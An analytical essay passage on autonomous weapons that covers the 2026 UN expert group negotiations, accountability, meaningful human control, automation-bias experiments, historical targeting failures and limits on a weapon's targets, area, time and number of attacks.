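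Delegations were still debating these provisions, by then paragraphs 43 to 47, in the week the group adopted the elements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that Ukraine wanted individual accountability to attach to the *use* of a weapon, and that Peru would have accepted "effective mechanisms" without the word "internal". Peru's change would have mattered, because an armed force that investigates only itself has little reason to find fault. Britain raised a point about the word "traceable" in a related paragraph. Some delegations took the word to mean that an attack could be traced to an accountable person, but engineers generally use it for the ability to reconstruct how a system was built and how it reached its output, which may be possible even when no one is to blame.

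The chair presented the adopted report a few days later and confirmed that the elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria welcomed the consensus but regretted that a few delegations had caused important paragraphs to be deleted at the last minute.

The draft's provisions would make it harder for a government to blame its software. They do not create a new crime or lower the standard of intent, so the officer in the tanker case would be no easier to convict. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control of the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a related criticism of the adopted report. He argues that once an enemy jams a drone, liability can depend only on what people did before launch,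 when they had not yet seen the target. He also objects that the text places no responsibility on the companies that build the systems. A company that hid a known fault would be an obvious party to blame, and might be the only one that knew about the fault.

### What the weapons would do to war

Autonomous weapons could make wars worse even if their use respected human dignity enough and their commanders were answerable enough. They could also make wars better, because armed forces would lose fewer soldiers, as they hope to, especially where drone pilots now have to work within range of enemy fire.

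Supporters also share Arkin's hope that autonomous weapons will lead to fewer crimes and mistakes. At the same meeting in September, two months after the strike on Zaporizhzhia, Russia's delegation said that it saw big humanitarian advantages in these weapons and no convincing argument for new restrictions on them.

Russell replies that people who make such claims assume armed forces would use autonomous weapons about as often as they use piloted drones, and against the same targets. Suppose a force makes 100 attacks with piloted drones and hits civilians in ten of them. Autonomous drones with half the error rate would hit civilians in five attacks out of 100. But if they are so cheap and easy to use that the force makes 300 attacks, it would hit civilians in 15. Comparing a machine with a soldier in a single attack leaves out the number of attacks, which depends on politics and price.

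For the same reason, critics fear that governments will go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers would die. This is plausible, but it also applies to cruise missiles, remotely piloted drones and good body armour. Risking fewer soldiers also helps a country that has too few to defend itself. A more specific danger is accidental escalation, since two opposing automated forces might respond to a false alarm before anyone could intervene. The physicist Jürgen Altmann warned in 2004 that autonomous weapons "would create strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Frank Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) concludes that such strategic risks, together with the ethical ones, outweigh the military benefits of unrestricted autonomy. Sauer wants a binding duty to retain human control but does not ask for a ban on every autonomous function.

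The ICRC warned in August 2026 that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire autonomous weapons designed to target people, and that police forces might use them. The law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort. The American contributor to the Bulletin debate observed that an armed drone cannot arrest anyone or plead self-defence, because nobody is threatening its life. If it kills a suspect who poses no immediate threat to others, it denies that person a trial.

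Santos thinks a ban could not stop this spread. He wrote that any robotics laboratory could build a crude autonomous weapon within weeks, and that a ban would drive the work underground. The parts are now even easier to buy, as the civilian computer in the Molniya shows. But a few home-made weapons are much less dangerous than a factory's output, and a ban would make it harder for legitimate companies to mass-produce autonomous weapons for export.

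Mass production is central to Russell's own argument that larger attacks would no longer need proportionally more people. Needing people limits how many drones an attacker can fly. The attacker also has to recruit, pay and persuade them, and some may refuse or reveal the plan. Russell imagines small, cheap quadcopters, a million of which could fit in a shipping container, and calls them "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

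Nuclear weapons already allow a few people to kill a great many, but they are expensive, and they destroy whatever the attacker might want to capture. Swarms could leave buildings intact and kill only selected people, such as, in Russell's examples, all the males between 12 and 60 in a city or all the members of a religious group. A killing campaign could also grow from ten victims to a hundred thousand by small steps. There would be no obvious threshold, like the first use of a nuclear bomb, at which the rest of the world would know that something unprecedented had begun.

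The million quadcopters are speculative, since someone would have to make, store and transport them, and defenders would adapt. But such an attack would not require accurate target recognition. Someone who wants to massacre a town will not mind if the software is wrong about one victim in five, so the technical problems that make lawful use difficult would do little to prevent a massacre. The risk of such an attack seems the strongest objection to a machine that performs as well as a soldier, because it does not depend on a disputed idea of dignity or on how a court would judge someone's intentions.

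### Which limit each objection supports

Campaigners often present these objections together as a case for a ban, but they apply to different weapons.

| Objection | Gun that shoots at missiles | Weapon that hunts radars | Weapon that hunts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must consider each death | No | Yes, because of the crew | Yes |
| Nobody should sort people by profile | No | No | Yes |
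| Nobody is to blame, or nobody intended it | Rarely | If civilians may be nearby | Yes |
| War becomes easier to start | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| A few people can kill very many | No | Hardly | Yes |

Asaro's version of the dignity argument comes closest to supporting a total ban, since it requires a human decision about the lives at stake every time a weapon uses lethal force. It would still allow the ship's gun if the gun shoots only at missiles. The worry about making war easier also applies to most autonomous weapons, but anyone who would ban them for that reason should explain why remotely piloted drones should still be allowed.

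The objection to sorting people by profile, the argument from scale and the ICRC's fears about policing and armed groups all support a ban on weapons that target people, which the ICRC has proposed. The problems of blame and intent mostly support regulation, because governments can reduce them by naming a responsible commander, keeping records and confining the weapon to places where its user can foresee what it will hit. If a machine is too unpredictable for these measures to help, Sparrow's argument is a good reason to ban it. Monika Chansoria, the third contributor to the Bulletin debate, preferred regulation to a ban, because better weapons might one day protect civilians from terrorists who hide among them.

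Russell has considered a narrower ban as a compromise. In 2019 he and a group that included supporters of autonomous weapons discussed a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small anti-personnel weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which states still roughly observe, set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, so they would have less reason to refuse. Russell still prefers a total ban, because accepting a size limit would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing to lower the limit.

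## Keeping a person in the decision to attack

A government that rejects a total ban can still require a person to take part in every decision to attack. Few governments would object to this in principle, but the rule is easy to satisfy on paper, because someone can approve every attack without deciding anything. The rule therefore has to specify what the person must know, how much time they need, and what they must be able to do.

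### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining it. In a memo to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36 argued that no state was likely to defend a weapon without any human control. But putting a person in the loop does not guarantee control, because that person might press a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information.

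Article 36 (2016) later listed four elements of control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and clear enough for its users to understand. Users need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon, and the place where they will use it. They must make their judgement in time for it to matter and have a chance to intervene. Finally, a system of accountability must cover the people who produce and maintain the weapon as well as the commander. The group did not say how much of each element is enough. It chose "meaningful" to mark a threshold that governments would still have to define. Critics are right that the word is vague, but in saying so they only restate the need for a definition.

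The full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the words "individual attacks" connect it to the laws of war, which require the people who plan or decide on an attack to judge each one separately and call it off if the facts change. One attack may include several shots at several objects. Article 36 fears that autonomy will stretch the concept until a commander can treat a month of strikes across a province as one attack. A single legal judgement at the start would then cover hundreds of strikes that nobody had examined, and some of them could be unlawful even if the operation as a whole looked acceptable. This argument applies even if the machines are accurate, because the law gives the duty to people, but it doesn't establish how big an attack may be.

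### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define control precisely. They started from a theory of free will in which people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. They then treated the weapon as part of the way its users decide, and arrived at two conditions for control.

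Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it would register children at the target if and only if they were there, and their presence would stop the attack. Because the condition covers what the system would do if the facts were different, a good record in familiar conditions doesn't prove that the system meets it. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The network that identified military vehicles by the ground around them fails the condition for the same reason.

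The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink. With weapons, the two kinds of understanding can be split between people. The programmers may know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Even if everyone is honest and hard-working, the weapon is then outside meaningful human control because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

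On this account, having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control, and a commander may control a weapon with nobody in the loop by understanding it and using it only where it will behave as intended. Asaro disagrees. He wants a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Control doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town meets both conditions for control, and is guilty because of it.

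Tracking is difficult because it requires a weapon to respond to the "relevant" reasons, and the people involved may have conflicting ones. The commander may want a rocket launcher destroyed at once, the legal adviser may want to wait until a clinic next door is empty, and the government may have promised its allies to avoid that district altogether. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons count. Engineers can't build such a weapon until someone with authority has settled that disagreement.

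### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the American delegation said that the laws of war do not require "human control" as such. They require distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is at most a means of meeting those requirements.

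In a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States argued that the important thing is for the machine to carry out the intention of the commander and the operator. A pilot who drops an unguided bomb controls the aim completely but may still hit a house next to the target. A homing missile steers itself after launch, beyond the pilot's control, but is more likely to hit the intended target. The word "judgment" also better identifies what is missing when the man with the fire button controls whether the weapon fires without judging whether it should.

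Requiring "appropriate judgment" also preserves a military option. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists three uses of autonomy, including selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. A strict rule of control over each attack might forbid this, whereas a rule of appropriate judgment allows it if the commander's earlier judgment was good enough. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so the state that uses the weapon decides what was appropriate, and outsiders have no standard to check that decision against. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because it does not change with the context.

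The chair of the Geneva talks tried to satisfy both sides with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which was in his draft by 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the dispute continued at the March 2026 session, where several states wanted to make such judgment and control binding throughout a weapon's life, while the United States opposed fixed thresholds that might constrain its operations. The Americans are right that no one level of human control suits both a ship's gun and a drone over a city, but a treaty could set different minimums for different uses. Their objection is therefore a stronger argument against a single threshold than against having thresholds at all.

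### Fifty seconds for a missile, twelve for a drone

Some approvals are empty because the person giving them has no time to think. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds. The crew need 10 seconds to confirm that the object is real and heading for the ship. They want to destroy it at least 3 kilometres out, a distance it covers in 10 seconds, and their interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. That leaves 25 seconds to decide. An officer can check whether a friendly aircraft is due from that direction, but cannot investigate further. If the missile flies low and the radar first detects it at 7.5 kilometres, no time is left to decide.

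Human Rights Watch (2025) told the expert group that kill switches also depend on having enough time to use them, and that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. The ship's crew can't do that if they have no time, so their most important decision is to switch the gun to automatic. This may well be good enough for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea.

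Other approvals are empty because one person has too many of them to make. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, and each requests permission to attack every two minutes. The operator then has an average of 12 seconds for each request, without a break. Requests do not arrive evenly, so at times the operator will have even less. If they come at random and each takes exactly 10 seconds to answer, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 25 seconds before the operator looks at a request, and in that time a car may have left the picture and a family may have entered it.

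If an operator needs a minute to check a target properly, one person can supervise two such drones, and ten drones need five operators. Supervision removes much of the saving in staff that makes large numbers of drones attractive, so commanders will be tempted to shorten the checks.

An investigator could also compare how often the operator refuses with how often the machine is wrong. At one request every 12 seconds, the operator answers 300 an hour. If tests show that 5% of the machine's proposals are wrong, the operator should refuse about 15 an hour. An operator who refuses only three has approved about 12 wrong attacks, even if all three refusals were correct. The comparison needs a reliable figure for the machine's errors under the same conditions, because a low refusal rate may only mean that the machine is rarely wrong.

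### What people do when a machine disagrees

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested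 or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice chosen at random should contradict a person about half the time, so they probably changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

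These figures measure how often people switched, including to the right answer. Participants also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing would be sensible to listen to an adviser described as well tested.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the original sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as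 age and skill, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not, which is sensible. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but say they cannot prove it. They tested the public in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft to begin with.

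By the researchers' count, both groups also rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 524 of these (four in nine) should have included AI advice. The count covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every round with advice, even those in which the cadet was right from the start and had no reason to switch.

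Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Their participants played drone operators and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot said whether it agreed with their answer, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and in fact it agreed or disagreed at random.

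| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, people also reversed their decision about firing in about two-thirds of cases. When it agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Online, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box in 65.1%, so a plain interface offers little protection against this deference.

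Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people unsure of themselves and never told them who had been right, so the participants couldn't find out that the robot was useless. The participants weren't soldiers, and real targeting doesn't depend on remembering a symbol. The experiment is still good evidence of what people do when they are unsure and can't check the answer, and an operator with 12 seconds and a blurred picture is in the same position.

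Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 62 American cadets spent three months working with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again. There was no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if people defer to robots and humans equally, replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

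These experiments took minutes or, in the last case, ended with one dilemma. None tested an officer who has watched a system be right 99 times out of 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more such errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, a better machine will make fewer mistakes, but its supervisor will catch a smaller share of them.

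### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked the airliner and could attack on its own in some modes, but in this case the crew made the decision to fire. Kahn and colleagues describe the disaster as algorithm aversion, because the system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

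The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. They had also linked it to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft. They expected an attack and, under stress, misread the evidence to fit that expectation, rather than weighing the system's data and deciding to overrule it. The captain had nearly four minutes, far more than in the missile example, but the extra time did not help because the information reaching him was wrong.

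During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. Eleven days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automatic tracking and friend-or-foe identification systems, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. British investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

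Both crews needed a quick way to check the claim that mattered. For the airliner, that was whether the aircraft was really descending, and for the Tornado, whether any friendly aircraft was due to return by that route. A rule telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Tornado, and a rule telling them to trust it less would have had the reverse effect.

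### Targets proposed by software in Gaza and Iran

With decision-support systems, people still decide whether to attack, so the quality of their approval matters even more than it does for a ship's gun. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, software that rated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the officers knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

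The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It said the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

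If the officers' account is right, the time was only part of the problem. Checking that the target is a man catches cases where the software has marked a woman, but it doesn't catch the error to worry about, which was mistaking a male teacher or policeman for a fighter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision was the confidence level, which works like the threshold in the example of the 1,000 vehicles. Whoever set it chose how many mistakes to accept across the whole population, but did not judge any particular man. The two accounts are compatible, and outsiders can't decide between them without records of how long analysts took and how often they rejected a target.

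In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call this kind of software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. The official American position is that people still exercise judgment over the use of force, and Kahn and colleagues also describe the software as delivering information to commanders "for decision".

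Software can speed up targeting and still give the commander more time to think, if it finds in a minute what a clerk took a day to find. But an American corps that tested Maven before the war needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. If both handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller team handled a hundred times as many, and some of the people no longer involved may have been the ones who noticed mistakes.

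Suppose 20 people work 12 hours each and review 1,000 targets in a day, with two people looking at every target. Each reviewer then has about seven minutes per target, which is enough to look at recent pictures and a map of protected sites, but not to go back through weeks of intelligence about who uses a building. The public reports on Iran give no comparable figure for the time commanders took, so they can't show whether commanders there checked targets carefully or approved them as a formality.

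### People also err, and supervision can cost lives

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks meaningful human control may be a red herring. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes two attacks in which people had plenty of control. In one, in 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A radar aircraft was supposed to coordinate the flights. One person on it had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

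The other attack was on a fixed target and was planned without time pressure. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away, and the review failed to catch the error. Having another officer approve the same coordinates would not have helped. Cummings thinks human control is most meaningful when people decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She would also require governments and manufacturers to certify that a weapon performs better than people.

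She argues convincingly that a human decision isn't necessarily a safe one. But her argument doesn't show that machines would have avoided these mistakes, since a missile would have flown to the same wrong coordinates. She also wrote in 2019 that computer vision was too unreliable for moving targets, so her own standard ruled out most autonomous attacks at the time. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but its accuracy drops sharply in unfamiliar places, which suggests that her worry still applies.

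Waiting for a person to approve defensive fire can get people killed. Cummings notes that even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time, and deciding whether to fire takes much longer. Suppose that 100 missiles and two friendly aircraft approach a base during a campaign, and that requiring approval saves both aircraft but lets five more missiles through. If each missile kills ten people, 50 people die because approval was required, and two crews are saved. Anyone who insists on approval in every case should be willing to make this calculation. The answer would change with different numbers, and a base near a busy airport would have many more than two friendly aircraft to protect.

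Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, draws the opposite conclusion from a mistake of his own. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) he describes a long mountain battle in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to decide whether to fire in close ground combat, because a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, and he believes computers lack the judgement to tell the difference. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

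His proposal depends on people and machines making different mistakes, so that each can catch some of the other's. It does not require people to be reliable, which matters because his own judgement failed with every advantage a platoon leader could have. But an operator who looks at the same picture as the machine will tend to make the same mistakes, and adds little except delay.

### Making the approval count

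Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. Measures like these reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But having people record an answer first is not enough. Participants in the drone experiments did that, and most still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs. They had only a fading memory to go back to, so an operator also needs evidence to re-examine, preferably from a different sensor or source.

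Training probably helps, as the West Point results suggest, and it should include plenty of false alarms, which the Patriot crew's training had lacked. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Explanations from the machine can help or mislead. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best measures made people verify the output themselves, while simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations could increase misplaced trust. In its December 2025 draft, the expert group asked for "understandable human-machine interfaces", but an interface that is easy to understand can still make a wrong target look convincing.

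A screen could show the best evidence against attacking a target next to the evidence for it, which is close to what Ramos wants. Tossell and colleagues similarly recommend that moral advice present competing considerations together, after watching cadets follow first one recommendation and then its opposite.

Armed forces could also test whether their operators are paying attention. Airport security services insert pictures of fake bombs into the X-ray images their staff inspect, and count how many the staff find. An army could do the same in exercises, using proposed targets it knows to be wrong. If operators approve most of these targets, the army should cut the number of requests per person until they no longer do. The share of wrong targets approved would be a checkable measure of one part of "meaningful" control.

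The weapon's default when its operator doesn't respond also matters. A drone looking for vehicles near a town should hold fire, but a gun facing an incoming missile 7.5 kilometres away is better set to shoot. If jamming cuts the link to a drone that is allowed to continue without it, no screen or training will help, and its commander can control it only through the restrictions set before launch.

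## Restricting targets, area, time and number of attacks

Even when nobody can supervise a weapon after launch, a person can decide beforehand what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The Harpy's operators already set some of these limits by choosing its search area and the radar signals it will respond to.

A weapon confined in this way is still autonomous. Hours before the expert group adopted its text in September 2026, the chair explained for the record the exclusion for weapons whose users choose a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, the phrase means a group that people have determined, such as a particular formation. If people give the weapon only a category and the weapon selects which objects to hit, paragraph 25 still covers it. "All the tanks in this valley" therefore looks like a category, even if the valley is small.

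### What a smaller area and a shorter time achieve

Suppose an army sends a drone to find rocket launchers in farming country, where milk tankers and a few other lorries look like launchers from above. The number of wrongful attacks it should expect is

look-alike civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × chance of misidentification

With 0.2 look-alikes per square kilometre per hour, an area of 25 square kilometres, a flight of 4 hours and a 2% chance of misidentifying each vehicle, this gives

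0.2 × 25 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.4

The drone comes across 20 look-alikes, and the army should expect two wrongful attacks in every five missions. If the commander cuts the area to 4 square kilometres and the flight to half an hour, the result is

0.2 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.008

or one wrongful attack in 125 missions. The software is the same in both cases.

The calculation assumes that look-alikes appear evenly across the area and throughout the flight, that the drone judges each one once, and that it attacks everything it identifies as a launcher. But lorries keep to roads, and a tanker parked in view all afternoon gives the drone many chances to misidentify it. The 2% error rate is the least reliable figure, because it comes from tests and recognition can be far worse in unfamiliar places. If the true rate in this valley is 30%, the long mission will produce six wrongful attacks on average and the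 short one 0.12. The formula also measures attacks rather than deaths, so an attack on a lorry with one driver counts the same as an attack on a full bus.

The short mission also finds fewer launchers. If the launchers are spread as evenly as the lorries, it finds a fiftieth as many, and an army that flies fifty short missions to compensate is back to 0.4 wrongful attacks. A tighter limit improves the ratio of right to wrong attacks only if the commander knows where a launcher is likely to be, for instance because one fired from behind a certain wood ten minutes ago, and confines the drone to that spot. Much of the limit's value is that it gives commanders a reason to seek such information.

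The location matters as much as the size. Around a dairy where ten look-alikes per square kilometre appear every hour, the short mission gives 10 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.4, the same as the long one over open country. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegation in Geneva said on 1 September that it wanted the text to mention adjusting an attack as well as limiting it, because the right measure is sometimes to change the time or place.

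### What a cap on attacks adds

A cap on the number of attacks does little if the estimate is right. If the long mission produces 0.4 wrongful attacks on average and the errors are independent, fewer than one mission in a hundred will produce three or more, so a cap of two will rarely prevent any. The cap is useful when the estimate is badly wrong. In the valley where the drone misidentifies 30% of look-alikes, it might make six wrongful attacks without a cap, but would have to stop after two attacks with one. If it can report what it has hit, or someone can go and look, people then have a chance to notice the fault. Norway argued on these grounds for a cap, after which the weapon would need new authorisation.

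The cap on the number of attacks has to apply to the whole operation. Thirty drones that may each attack twice can make 60 attacks, and if their shared target profile has a fault, they will all make the same mistake.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Limits of this kind suit weapons that people can use lawfully if they are careful, but they don't help with a weapon that nobody could use lawfully anywhere. Many governments therefore favour a two-tier approach, in which the rules prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland told the expert group on 3 September that it would judge the text partly by whether it kept this division, and the United States said it was looking at the text in much the same way. Countries that disagree about much else can accept the two tiers because the approach leaves open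 which weapons to prohibit.

The first tier of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering by their nature, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any others that nobody can use lawfully. The draft also prohibited using an otherwise lawful weapon to attack civilians, or using it when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The second tier listed measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control, including limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks.

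Much of this was deleted in the final week. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compared the June 2026 draft with the adopted report and listed the deletions. A few days after the adoption, the chair described the result to the committee preparing the review conference, and the United Nations transcribed that meeting too. The table draws on both accounts. "Apparently kept" means the provision was in the text during the final session and the article does not list it as deleted.

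| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons nobody can use lawfully | Use prohibited | Apparently kept |
| Use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Prohibited | Removed |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
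| Types of target, duration and area | States should limit them | Apparently kept |
| Number of attacks | States should limit it | Removed |
| Attacks on "military objects" only | States should ensure this | Removed before the final session |
| Changes to the mission by the machine | None that are significant without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
| Deactivation | In good time, or by a built-in mechanism | Apparently kept |

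The most serious loss is the ban on using a weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects. In the farming example, it would have stopped a commander from using the drone without any idea of how often it mistook tankers for launchers, or how many tankers there were. 한겨레21 reports that Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". Its delegation argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate the harm from the information available, but does not require anyone to foresee the weapon's effects, because surprises are common in battle. The United States objected that the paragraph repeated another one, which already required states to follow the law when using these weapons. Austria replied that the paragraph had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

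Israel's argument is weak because the paragraph did not require perfect foresight. Singapore had explained the day before that "anticipated" has a less strict meaning in the laws of war, where lawyers assess a weapon by the effects of its normal or expected use. The American objection is partly right, since Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker cannot limit its effects as the protocol requires. But neither the United States nor Israel has joined that protocol, and the paragraph would have put the rule in a text that both had accepted.

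The chair cut the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the cut. Without the paragraph, a government may wait until it has paid for a finished weapon before asking whether anyone can use it lawfully.

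Delegations spent hours on the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". A year earlier, Pakistan had explained that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the harm would be excessive, and that control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. Israel feared that the original phrase implied continuous supervision, while Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" might include a machine that controls itself. Mission limits show why Pakistan's concern was reasonable. If planning software draws the search area and sets the timer, and an officer only starts the mission, the drone is under control, but it is hard to say whether the officer or the software controls it.

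### How binding the limits are

The main question about the remaining limits is whether states have to apply them. On 1 September, Israel, Canada, Australia and Finland told the group that these limits were examples to choose from as circumstances required. The ICRC, Pakistan, Belgium and others wanted them to be a minimum for every autonomous weapon. The chair proposed an opening sentence that, in Norway's approving words, "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". This was a skilful way to reach consensus, but it lets each government interpret the limits as it chooses.

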